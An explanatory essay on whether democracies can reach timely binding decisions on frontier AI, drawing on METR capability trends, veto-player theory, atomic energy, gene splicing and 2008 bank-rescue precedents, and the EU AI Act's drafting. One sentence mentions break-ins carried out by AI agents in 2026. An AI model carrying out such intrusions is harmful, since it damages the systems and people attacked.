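# Can democracies reach timely binding decisions on frontier AI governance?

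## What counts as a timely and binding decision

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. These systems write, translate, program and answer questions across many fields, whereas older AI products did a single job, such as reading X-rays. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, train frontier systems, and democratic governments have been trying since 2021 to decide what those companies must do before and after a release. This is difficult in large part because the systems improve within months, while a major law usually takes years. A government can therefore reach a sensible decision too late, or hurry and make a rule that nobody can enforce.

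Most lawmakers use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a proxy for how advanced the model is. The familiar thresholds are 10²⁵ operations in the European Union and 10²⁶ in California. A statute that instead referred to "the best systems of the day" would cover different systems every few months, and a company could not tell whether the law applied to it. Many laws add a size test and put the heaviest duties on frontier developers (companies that train models above the compute threshold) with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

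### Binding on whom

A binding decision is a rule that a public authority can enforce against a company that does not consent to it. If the company refuses to comply, the state must be able to fine it, obtain a court order against it or keep its product off the market. A commitment signed by chief executives is not binding if the only consequence of refusing to comply is bad press or worse relations with ministers.

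In a voluntary audit, the developer can control what is disclosed, as METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, found in 2026. From 12 August to 29 October, its researchers worked with internal data at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. They concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The terms allowed Anthropic to black out non-public information, and by METR's account the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that audit requirements are only slowly taking shape in state laws and in Congress. Until they exist, METR needs a company's permission to get access. Under a statutory audit, a developer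 could also claim trade secrets, but a regulator or judge would rule on the claim.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "binding" in another sense. It proposes a ladder from L0 to L5 for how much power an authority, such as a ministry or a company, has handed to a democratic process, such as a citizens' panel. At L0 the authority decides alone. At L1 the panel only informs the decision. At L2 the panel writes a complete decision, which takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance. From L3 upwards the authority has no veto, and the paper calls results binding only at these levels. The ladder helps prevent the common mistake of confusing a panel's prominence with its power, since a panel can be large, representative and famous and still be at L1. The test of refusal is still needed, because a company that promises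 its users an L3 process has bound only itself unless a public authority can hold it to the promise.

### Four dates

Four dates make it possible to compare laws from countries with very different procedures:

- Introduction, the day on which someone with the right to do so formally puts the bill before the legislature.
- Enactment, the day of the last vote or signature that the bill needs to become law.
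- First duty in force, the first day on which a frontier developer has to do something because of the law.
- First enforcement, the day on which a public authority first fines, sues or gives orders to a developer under it.

The decision interval runs from introduction to any one of the other three dates, and the choice can reverse the judgment of whether a law was timely. A legislature may enact a bill in nine months and then postpone every duty for two years, so stopping the count at enactment would make the process look faster than it was. Waiting for the first fine can make it look too slow, because an empty enforcement record may result from neglect or from companies obeying the law. Introduction is also an imperfect starting point, since ministries often consult and draft for a year or more beforehand, but its date is on record everywhere, unlike the date when a government began considering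 the law.

Whether a decision is timely depends mainly on when the duty it creates starts to apply. That has to happen before the harm lawmakers want to prevent occurs, and while frontier systems still resemble the ones lawmakers had in mind.

### Too late and too early

Scholars of technology law call the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than its law the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert devoted an edited volume to it in 2011. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, lists it among ten challenges for policymakers but makes no policy recommendations. According to the report, the best systems improve markedly from month to month, while major legislation "typically takes years to draft, negotiate, and implement". Its example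 is the training-compute threshold. Developers have learned to get better answers by letting a finished model compute for longer before it replies, a technique called inference-time scaling, and a threshold that counts only training operations misses this gain.

Acting faster would not be enough, because a legislature can also act too early. David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, firms and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. He cites a British royal commission of the 1900s on the motor car, whose members thought its most serious problem was dust from untarred roads. He advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, since no amount of study would remove the early ignorance.

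Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting on thin evidence can entrench useless or harmful rules, but waiting for strong evidence leaves society exposed to harm in the meantime. The closely related Collingridge dilemma concerns a different risk of waiting, that the technology becomes harder to change. Frontier AI seems to face both problems. A few models already underpin services in health care, finance and education, and Bengio and colleagues note that fixing models after deployment disrupts whatever depends on them.

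### How fast the frontier moves

The usual measure of the speed of AI progress is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the version with a 50% success rate. The METR team timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, ran AI models on the same tasks, and estimated the task length at which each model succeeds half of the time. A model with a one-hour horizon has even odds of completing a task that takes a skilled person an hour, however long the model itself takes.

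In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated the trend with 228 tasks, and the result depended on the starting year. The horizon doubled every 196.5 days over the whole series since 2019, every 130.8 days since 2023 (confidence interval 107 to 161), and every 88.6 days since 2024, though METR gave no interval for the last figure. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and growth on some capabilities remained exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That article gives the earlier trend as a doubling every four months. Four months is a fair single estimate of the doubling time at the end of 2026, with a range of three to seven.

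METR's estimate of how quickly time horizons double is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. It put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, but *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the interval around that estimate runs from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few tasks remained that could show its upper limit. The data are also weakest for long tasks. In January, METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more but had measured human times for only 5 of them, and it relied on estimates for the rest. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, varied the human times within their uncertainty. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the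 human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis did not account for the possibility that METR gave the harder tasks to more capable people, which could change the doubling time too.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, raised the subtler problem that human time converts unevenly into difficulty for an AI. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly harder, so a rise from 3 to 30 minutes is a much smaller achievement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Frontier models crossed this easier range between GPT-4 (March 2023, about 4 minutes) and o1 (December 2024, about 40 minutes), which must account for part of the measured speed. It does not explain the speed since then, because the horizon grew eighteenfold in the 14 months from o1 to Claude Opus 4.6, doubling about every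 three and a half months. Even the bottom of Opus 4.6's 5-to-66-hour interval would give a doubling time of just under five months.

A more serious dispute is over how well the tasks represent real work. They are self-contained and easy to check, unlike most office work. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used figures that OpenAI and Google have published about work inside their own companies. He calculates that AI agents complete tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after an adjustment for ambiguous or impossible assignments) and 9 minutes at Google with 80% success. These times are more than thirty times shorter than benchmark-based estimates. He adds that the OpenAI figure grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

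OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a different impression at lower success rates. From March to October, the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the task length they could manage at those success rates more than doubled in seven months. The two findings can both be right if agents can complete longer tasks occasionally before they can complete them reliably.

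The thirtyfold gap between AI's performance on benchmarks and in offices suggests less present danger, but if the gap stays constant, lawmakers still face the same speed of change. Naam's second finding, that growth has slowed, would ease the pacing problem if it lasted, but so far it rests on a few months at one company. There is also reason to expect growth to speed up. Infobae reports that METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to the company's use of AI in its own research, though METR stressed that this share is very uncertain.

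### Two years in a legislature

If the horizon doubles every *d* months, a legislative process of *T* months multiplies it by 2^(*T*/*d*). For a process of 24 months the published doubling times give these results:

| Doubling time | Doublings in 24 months | Growth of the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (METR's original estimate) | 3.4 | about 11 times |
| 130.8 days (METR, since 2023) | 5.6 | about 48 times |
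| 4 months (round figure for late 2026) | 6 | 64 times |
| 88.6 days (METR, since 2024) | 8.2 | about 300 times |

The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 would grow to about 130 hours, a little over three working weeks, if it rose elevenfold over 24 months, and to 768 hours, about 19 working weeks, if it rose 64-fold. If the legislature then allows companies another year before the first duty applies, the interval becomes 36 months and the multiples become 35 and 512. These are not forecasts, since the trend may change, but past growth offers a check on the order of magnitude. METR's estimates rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 214 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025, a 61-fold increase in 29 months. The European Union took longer, just over three years, to enact its AI Act.

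Growth on this scale makes some rules outdated faster than others. Suppose a bill in March 2023 had required special safeguards for any model that could finish an hour-long programming task. No model was close to doing so at the time. By August 2025 the leading models were well past that threshold, so it would not have helped a regulator decide which of them deserved attention. Such a rule relies on a guess about the technology that goes out of date. A duty to publish a safety plan, report serious incidents or admit an auditor relies much less on guesswork because it governs the relation between a company and an authority, and each new report updates its content without another vote.

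Parts of a reporting duty do become outdated. The threshold that decides who must report is a guess, as inference-time scaling has shown, and so is any test the statute names. METR conceded in January that its task set had relatively few tasks left that the newest models could not do, and the full title of the November update by Kinniment and colleagues ends "and are getting harder to measure". A reporting duty also does less than a prohibition, because a regulator who learns of a danger but has no power to act on it can only publish what she knows. Legislators who choose reporting over capability limits therefore accept a weaker rule in exchange for one that lasts longer. Perhaps unsurprisingly, OpenAI itself favours a legal duty on AI companies to report signs that AI is speeding up AI development.

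### Veto players, monitors and mediators

In most democracies no single person or body can change the law. In *Veto Players* (2002), George Tsebelis compares constitutions by whose agreement a change requires, and he calls those people and bodies veto players. Some, such as a president or a second chamber, get their veto from the constitution, and others are parties in a governing coalition. The law can change only if there is an alternative that every veto player prefers to it.

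Suppose the strictness of AI law runs from 0 to 10, the present law is at 2, and three veto players have ideal points of 3, 6 and 8. The player at 3 accepts anything closer to 3 than the present law is, which means anything up to 4. The other two would accept much stricter law, but all three must agree, so the law can't go beyond 4. Now suppose there is a fourth player at 1. That player rejects everything above 2, and the other three reject everything below it, so the law cannot change. If the fourth player were at 7 instead, the original three could still agree on the same changes, and the fourth would accept them too. The number of veto players is therefore a poor guide to how easily the law can change unless their positions are also known. Tsebelis showed that adding a veto player never makes change easier and often makes it harder.

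The same arithmetic suggests how a deadlock can end. Suppose that an accident, or a leap in capability, makes the existing law much laxer in practice, moving it from 2 to 0 without a vote. The player at 1 now accepts anything up to 2, and a modest law can pass. Political scientists call such a sudden, visible event a focusing event. Fragmentation also has benefits. A law that many players had to accept is hard to repeal, so companies can plan around it, and Tsebelis argued that agencies and courts gain room to act where legislators can seldom agree to overrule them. In a federal country, a state can also legislate while the national parliament does nothing.

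John Keane's *The Life and Death of Democracy* (2009) describes "monitory democracy", a form that has spread since 1945, in which many bodies outside parliament scrutinise power between elections, such as ombudsmen, audit offices, public inquiries, human-rights groups, investigative reporters and citizens' panels. These monitors slow decisions because each gives opponents another place to demand a study, ask for a consultation or start a lawsuit. They also find problems that ministers have missed or would rather not see, and can announce them without waiting for an election. METR is a monitor of this sort, but it needs the permission of the company it watches.

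Much of the work of turning a warning into a statute falls to mediating organisations, which carry knowledge, demands or compromises between the public, experts, companies and lawmakers. Alexis de Tocqueville argued in *Democracy in America* (1835 and 1840) that associations let citizens who are weak alone act together. E. E. Schattschneider held in *Party Government* (1942) that modern democracy is unthinkable without parties. In 1992, Peter Haas described "epistemic communities", networks of specialists whose shared understanding of a problem shapes what governments want.

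Mediation takes time because every organisation has members to consult and a position to defend, and it can distort the result where the best-funded organisations speak for companies. But it can also save time, since a party leader can deliver a majority in one conversation and an association can settle its members' disagreements before a bill reaches committee. Expert bodies can give lawmakers definitions and tests they could not have written themselves, which is probably the most useful contribution in a field where the facts change during drafting.

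### Are democracies too slow by design?

William Scheuerman, in *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004), traced the difficulty to an old division of labour. Classical liberal thinkers expected the legislature to deliberate at leisure and set general rules for the future, the executive to act quickly in the present, and the courts to judge the past. This division works as long as the future resembles the present closely enough for general rules to fit it. When technology and the economy speed up, statutes become outdated sooner and power shifts to the executive, which can act faster. Scheuerman worries more that presidents and ministries will decide alone than that nobody will decide.

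Hartmut Rosa is more pessimistic. In *Social Acceleration* (2005, in English 2013), he argued that engineers can speed up technical processes almost without limit, but citizens cannot form a common will much faster than before, because they have to organise, listen and change their minds. He thinks this takes longer as societies grow more diverse, while events leave less time for it, so politics falls behind the rest of society and is limited to fixing problems.

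Defenders of democratic slowness reply that delay catches mistakes. James Madison made this case for a second chamber in the *Federalist* essays, and Enow, a public-policy student at Oxford, applies it to AI in her essay *The 30-Day problem*. Some strategists speak of a "democracy speed gap", meaning that authoritarian governments can order the use of an AI system without debate or judicial review. Enow answers that speed without scrutiny leads to serious failures. She contrasts China's Covid-tracking apps, whose false alarms confined people to their homes, with the European Union's long deliberations, which covered bias, transparency and accountability. Two chosen examples are weak evidence, and deploying AI quickly is different from regulating it quickly. Delay also improves a decision only if the technology changes little in the meantime. With a doubling time of four months, legislators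 may be refining their knowledge of systems that are no longer at the frontier.

Delegation is the more practical answer. A legislature can set aims, powers and penalties in a statute and leave thresholds and tests to an agency. Enow proposes standing expert bodies that make quick technical decisions within limits set by elected representatives, subject to audit and review. Delegation shortens every later update but not the first interval, because the statute that creates the agency must still pass all the veto players. It also moves power in the direction Scheuerman feared, and much therefore depends on whether legislators can follow what the agency does and take the power back.

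In *On the Importance of Getting Things Done* (2012), Jane Mansbridge argued that democratic theory, above all in the United States, grew out of resistance to tyranny and so explains how to stop governments much better than how they should act. But large, interdependent societies need more and more goods that everyone enjoys whether or not they have paid, which gives each member a reason to let others pay. Only coercion that people accept as legitimate will supply such goods. Frontier AI safety fits this description well. Bengio and colleagues observe that a company that delays a release for further tests risks losing its market to a less cautious rival. An enforceable rule for all competitors can remove the temptation to skip those tests, which a voluntary promise leaves in place. On Mansbridge's argument, blocking even a flawed bill does some harm, because until some rule binds them, developers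 decide among themselves how much testing is enough.

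## Earlier decisions on atomic energy, gene splicing and failing banks

American lawmakers have sometimes dealt with unfamiliar, urgent matters in much less than two years. Within a year of the bombing of Hiroshima, Congress decided who would control atomic energy. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, regulated gene splicing in seven months, while Congress tried and failed to do the same. In 2008 Congress authorised a $700 billion rescue of the banks 18 days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt.

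### Atomic energy, 1945–46

The War Department drafted the first atomic energy bill before the public knew the bomb existed. Its lawyers Kenneth Royall and William Marbury wrote the text, and a committee advising President Truman reviewed it on 19 July 1945, less than three weeks before Hiroshima. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced the bill on 3 October. It gave a part-time commission control over all forms of atomic energy and left daily management to an administrator and a deputy, who could both be serving military officers. It also set harsh penalties for breaches of secrecy. Garisto (2021), in *December 1945*, puts them at up to ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine, while the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gives five years and $100,000.

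Truman wanted the bill passed quickly, and May allowed one day of hearings, on 9 October. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project (the wartime programme that built the bomb), testified for the bill, as did the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant. They argued that only government control could prevent misuse, according to the online history *The Manhattan Project*. Many of the project's scientists were appalled. Leo Szilard, Edward Condon and Harold Urey called the single day of hearings a "shocking abuse of legislative discretion".

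According to Garisto, the scientists wanted civilian control, freedom to share their research, and international control of atomic weapons. By the end of October, the four main Manhattan Project sites had agreed to send people to Washington to meet senators three times a week. The scientists' new federation had only a small office and one secretary, but the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a union federation, supported its campaign. May conceded a second day of hearings, and TIME's *THE ATOMIC AGE* reported that his committee had begun to overhaul the bill in response to many protests. Truman withdrew his support for the bill before the end of November. A special Senate committee, with Condon as its adviser, spent most of November and December learning nuclear physics. Its chairman, Brien McMahon, introduced a replacement bill on 20 December.

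The scientists' organisations won civilian control of atomic energy, but they lost much of the argument about secrecy and did not get international control. McMahon's bill replaced the part-time commission with five full-time civilians and dropped the exemption that let serving officers hold the top posts. It also had a section called "Dissemination of Information", which promised the openness the scientists had asked for. After news broke in February 1946 of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, Congress renamed the section "Control of Information" and made all data on the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced them. It also added a committee through which the armed forces could advise the commission. The National WWII Museum credits the scientists with relaxing the restrictions on sharing knowledge, which is hard to reconcile with this final text.

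Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, and the civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over on 1 January 1947. Congress moved this quickly partly because the bomb's effects were not in doubt and the government already owned the plants. Congress also left the technical decisions to the new commission. The War Department's draft started the debate early, although the scientists succeeded largely by slowing that draft down.

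The haste still left gaps. The US Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) acknowledged that the effects of civilian atomic energy "cannot now be determined". Congress left almost no room for private nuclear power stations and had to rewrite the law in 1954. Secrecy did further damage. The Senate had not seen the wartime agreement on sharing nuclear technology with Britain, and the act cut Britain off. McMahon told Winston Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no McMahon Act if senators had seen the agreement.

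As with atomic energy, some of the people who build AI are also warning legislators about it. In 1945 the parties had no settled positions on atomic energy, so a few hundred scientists with expertise and no political experience could change votes. But the government already owned the technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved laboratories and factories from the army to a civilian agency, and no company had an atomic product to defend. Frontier AI developers have products, investors and lobbyists, and a legislature that wanted similar control over AI would first have to take it from them.

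### Gene splicing, 1974–77

Gene splicing, or recombinant DNA research, joins genetic material from different organisms and lets it multiply in a host, usually a bacterium. In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or genes from animal viruses, although no one had been hurt. About 140 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 and agreed to replace the pause with graded precautions. Experiments that seemed riskier required more tightly sealed laboratories and hosts less able to survive outside them.

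The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned this scheme into guidelines on 23 June 1976, almost two years after Berg's letter. The guidelines applied only to research that the agency funded. A university that ignored them could lose its grants, but they did not bind companies that paid for their own experiments. The process was also narrow. The organisers of Asilomar kept biological weapons and the genetic modification of humans off the agenda, and most of the people who set the precautions would also have to follow them.

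In 1977, members of Congress tried to close the gap with more than a dozen bills. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted an independent national commission and would have let cities and states set stricter rules. A rival House bill by Paul Rogers would have given the task to the federal health department and used federal preemption to prevent the patchwork of local requirements that many scientists feared.

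Preemption means that federal law displaces state or local law. Under Rogers's bill, a city would have had to justify any rule stricter than the national one. While the two camps argued, microbiologists concluded in the spring and summer of 1977 that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, and scientific societies used this conclusion to lobby against the bills. Kennedy gave up his own bill in September, and Congress never passed a law on the subject.

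By then, Cambridge had acted on its own. Harvard University planned a laboratory for moderately risky gene-splicing experiments, and some of its own biologists objected. Mayor Alfred Vellucci opened a public hearing on 23 June 1976, the day the NIH released its guidelines. On 7 July the city council voted for a three-month moratorium on the riskier work, and it later extended the moratorium. The city relied on Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to comply in good faith, and both did.

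The city then appointed a review board of residents who did not work in the field. Its chairman ran a heating-oil business, and the members included nurses, an engineer, a doctor and Sheldon Krimsky, a Tufts University philosopher who later wrote a history of the controversy, *Genetic Alchemy* (1982). Over about four months they questioned scientists on both sides and had them debate each other. The board unanimously recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with some extra safeguards, and the council made this law on 7 February 1977. The ordinance covered all gene-splicing research in the city, whoever paid for it. The city could fine a violator $200 a day and close the laboratory.

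The council reached this binding decision without an accident to prompt it. A single council could make the law, the laboratories were at known addresses, and the NIH had already written most of the technical rules. The residents therefore only had to decide whether those rules were good enough and make them compulsory. Cambridge gave up less scrutiny for speed than Congress did in the other two cases, though the city had asked its board only about public health, which left out wider ethical objections. The ordinance did not drive the industry away, since the biotechnology company Biogen opened laboratories in Cambridge in the early 1980s.

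Gene splicing is the closest of the three precedents to frontier AI, because lawmakers had to act on a danger that experts disputed and nobody could yet measure. The Cambridge method of making an existing technical standard compulsory could work for AI too, but a city that can inspect a local laboratory has little control over a model trained elsewhere and offered online. The NIH's method would be much weaker, since frontier developers do not depend on research grants. Lawmakers also benefited from reassuring early experience with gene splicing, which they cannot count on with AI.

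### The bank rescue of 2008

Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, and the government agreed to an $85 billion rescue of the insurer AIG the next day. On 18 September Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson and Ben Bernanke, chairman of the Federal Reserve, met the leaders of Congress. Bernanke reportedly told them that without action there might be no economy by Monday. Two days later Paulson sent Congress a three-page proposal to buy up to $700 billion of mortgage-backed securities, the assets at the centre of the panic. He could act this quickly because two of his aides had drawn up a plan for such an emergency earlier in the year.

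Congress removed a clause in Paulson's text that would have barred courts and other agencies from reviewing his decisions. The House still rejected the expanded bill on 29 September by 228 votes to 205, and the Dow Jones share index fell about 7% that day. The Senate put a revised version into an unrelated bill, added provisions worth an estimated $150 billion, and passed it on 1 October. The House accepted it on 3 October by 263 to 171, and President Bush signed it within hours.

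In Tsebelis's terms, the market's fall made the status quo worse for members who had voted no, while the additions brought the bill closer to what they wanted. Both changes came in the same four days, so one cannot tell from the votes how much of the reversal was due to fear.

The small number of large banks made the rescue seem necessary, because the failure of one could bring down others. It also made the rescue easy to carry out. On 13 October Paulson summoned the heads of nine large banks, and by that evening all nine had agreed to take a total of $125 billion in government capital. They had limited freedom to refuse. In talking points published in 2009 by the campaign group Judicial Watch, the Treasury warned the banks that their regulators would require them to take capital in any case.

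By then Paulson was buying shares in the banks instead of the bad mortgage assets he had proposed to buy. The act allowed this because it let him buy any other financial instrument he considered necessary for market stability, after consulting Bernanke. In December the administration used the same fund to support the carmakers General Motors and Chrysler. Congress had created a special inspector general and an oversight panel, but they mostly examined decisions the Treasury had already taken. The flexibility was useful in a panic, but it meant that members could not have known the programme's main use when they voted for it. The final cost was about $31 billion by a 2024 Congressional Budget Office estimate, far below the sum Congress authorised.

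The rescue act also differed from a safety law in that most of its conditions, such as limits on executive pay, applied to companies that took the money. Broad new rules for banks came with the Dodd-Frank Act, which President Obama signed on 21 July 2010, 22 months after Lehman failed. Regulators did not complete one of that act's best-known parts, the Volcker rule against banks trading for their own profit, until December 2013.

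As in banking, power in AI is concentrated in a few companies that know more about their risks than the government does. A government could get the heads of the frontier developers into one room as easily as Paulson gathered the heads of the banks. But it would probably be asking them to stop something profitable, whereas Paulson was offering capital. He could also rely on regulators with legal powers, staff and long experience of the banks, and on markets that showed the damage by the hour.

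### Does AI governance need a crisis?

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon gave an influential account of how sudden events lead to laws. A focusing event draws attention to a problem, but a law follows only if someone has a workable proposal and the political mood favours it. Kingdon called the short period when all three coincide a policy window. The 2008 banking crisis fits this account well, because the Treasury had a plan ready when the panic began.

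In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, written for the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to AI. They argue that rapid progress may become possible only when inaction becomes too damaging for governments and companies to ignore. Their claim is about international coordination, above all between the United States and China, not whether one democracy can regulate its own companies. They do not want a crisis, and they call preparing for one "second-best".

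Their three case studies are the financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic. They attribute the strong response to the financial crisis to four conditions: all major economies suffered, experts understood the cause, institutions already existed, and a few authorities could act. Most of these conditions were absent in the pandemic. Its official death toll is over 7 million, yet governments made few lasting arrangements for handling the next such threat. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and led Britain to centralise its response to cyberattacks, but changed little internationally.

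These cases support the view that a crisis can help, and that its size matters less than the institutions already in place. The cases cannot show that a crisis is necessary, because Wilkinson and colleagues selected only crises. In a counterexample they mention, negotiators had a draft agreement to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases, years before countries adopted it as the Kigali Amendment in 2016. They say adoption depended on political alignment, and they name no disaster that brought this about.

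Hiroshima is harder for the theory to explain. Few events have drawn more attention to a technology, and Congress passed a national law within a year, but the scientists never got the international control they wanted. The United States presented a plan to the United Nations in June 1946, but it failed as the Cold War was beginning. A shock may make cooperation harder if one power sees it as a danger to all and another sees it as its rival's advantage. An AI accident could easily be such a shock, since its cause might be disputed and most of the harm might fall on one country. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026, for example, did not hit the major powers equally.

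For domestic law, the intervals from the start of the formal process to enactment suggest a more limited role for crises:

| Decision | Start | Enactment | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act | 3 October 1945 (May-Johnson bill) | 1 August 1946 | 302 days |
| Cambridge ordinance | 7 July 1976 (moratorium vote) | 7 February 1977 | 215 days |
| Bank rescue act | 20 September 2008 (Paulson's proposal) | 3 October 2008 | 13 days |
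| Dodd-Frank Act | 2 December 2009 (House bill) | 21 July 2010 | 231 days |

The rescue act needs a different starting date because the Senate added it to a mental-health bill introduced in March 2007, and counting from then would give almost 19 months. The laws that set rules for unwilling parties took seven to ten months, whether they followed a bombing, a financial crisis or a dispute over a university laboratory. Only the law that mainly provided money took days. Four cases chosen for their speed can't establish a general rule, but they show that a democracy can make binding law in under a year without a catastrophe to prompt it. If AI time horizons double every four months, they grow roughly three- to sixfold in seven to ten months, compared with 64-fold in two years.

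Wilkinson and colleagues are most convincing when they recommend drafting agreements in advance and giving governments emergency powers with fixed triggers, limited by courts and transparency rules. Legislators could then debate those powers before an emergency, which Congress had little chance to do in September 2008. However, it would matter who wrote the drafts. In October 1945 the War Department had its text ready, and it took a public campaign to replace it.

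## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union needed almost 38 months to enact its AI Act, nearly four times as long as Congress needed to legislate on atomic energy. The Act was the first law in a democracy to put binding duties on the developers of frontier models, but the bill the European Commission introduced on 21 April 2021 contained no such duties. The bill sorted AI systems by use, banning a few uses such as social scoring, setting strict requirements for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment, and leaving most other software, such as spam filters, alone. Sorting by use works badly for a general-purpose model, because the developer cannot know in advance what customers will do with it.

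### Who had to agree

Only the Commission, the Union's executive, can propose a law of this kind, and two other bodies must then adopt the same text. The European Parliament, which voters elect directly, decides by a simple majority. The Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the 27 member states, needs the votes of at least 15 states that together have at least 65% of the Union's population. Four states that together have more than 35% of the population can block a law.

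The treaties provide for up to three readings, in which Parliament and Council amend each other's text. The two avoid most of this through trilogues, closed meetings in which small teams from each side negotiate, with the Commission taking part. Each side agrees its position beforehand and votes on the whole deal afterwards. Trilogues save months, but outsiders can seldom tell which side made which concessions.

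The main dates come from the Council of the EU's *Timeline* and the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*, an official summary:

| Step | Date | Full months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the Act | 21 April 2021 | 0 |
| Council agrees its position | 6 December 2022 | 19 |
| Parliament agrees its position | 14 June 2023 | 25 |
| Trilogue ends in a deal | 9 December 2023 | 31 |
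| Signature (enactment) | 13 June 2024 | 37 |
| Entry into force | 1 August 2024 | 39 |
| Duties on general-purpose models begin | 2 August 2025 | 51 |
| Commission can enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | 63 |

Deciding what the law would require took only about half of the 63 months. Formalities after the deal took almost eight more. The member states' ambassadors approved the text on 2 February 2024 and two parliamentary committees followed on 13 February, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024). The full Parliament voted for it in March by 523 to 46, with 49 abstentions. After lawyers and translators checked the wording, the Council adopted it unanimously in May. The last 24 months were waiting periods that legislators wrote into the Act to give companies and regulators time to prepare.

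### What ChatGPT changed

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the Council settled its position. The Council's text already had some provisions on general-purpose AI, but it left the Commission to work out later how the high-risk rules should apply to such systems. Parliament did not vote until June 2023, so it had six months to react. It adopted separate duties for the developers of "foundation models", the large models on which products such as ChatGPT run. Parliament's text also largely exempted research, which caused problems three years later.

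The slow procedure helped Parliament in this case because a bill on AI was already under way, and members could add the new rules by amendment. If the Union had finished the Act in 2022, the Commission would have had to consult, draft and propose another law, and both chambers would have had to start again.

### The dispute over foundation models

By autumn 2023, Parliament and Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency, favoured a tiered approach. It would have required developers of "high-impact" models to let testers attack a model before its release and outsiders audit it afterwards. The talks broke down on 10 November because France, Germany and Italy rejected the approach, according to Verfassungsblog (2023), an online journal of constitutional law.

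Eight days later the three governments circulated a joint paper, which Euractiv (2023) summed up as a call for "mandatory self-regulation". They argued that the danger lies in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself. Developers would publish technical data sheets and follow a code of conduct, and could face sanctions only after breaking the code repeatedly, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. The three countries have about 47% of the Union's population, which was more than enough to block the Act, but blocking it also required four states, so they needed one more country, however small.

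Two start-ups had lobbied for much the same position. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, reports that Mistral AI, a French company with 22 employees, met a senior Commission official within about two months of its founding in April 2023. Its main lobbyist was Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital affairs who had called for more regulation while in office. In Germany, Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. The company insisted in its lobby papers that the law should cover applications and not models, as the German government also came to argue.

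This evidence shows that the companies had access and that their arguments matched their governments' positions, but it cannot show that lobbying changed anyone's mind. Both governments had their own reasons to want a domestic AI industry. Mistral also denied lobbying to block the rules, according to *France’s Mistral dials up call for EU AI Act to fix rules*, a TechCrunch report from that November.

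The negotiators reached a deal on 9 December after about 36 hours of talks. Under the Act, all developers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also notify the Commission, test the models, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

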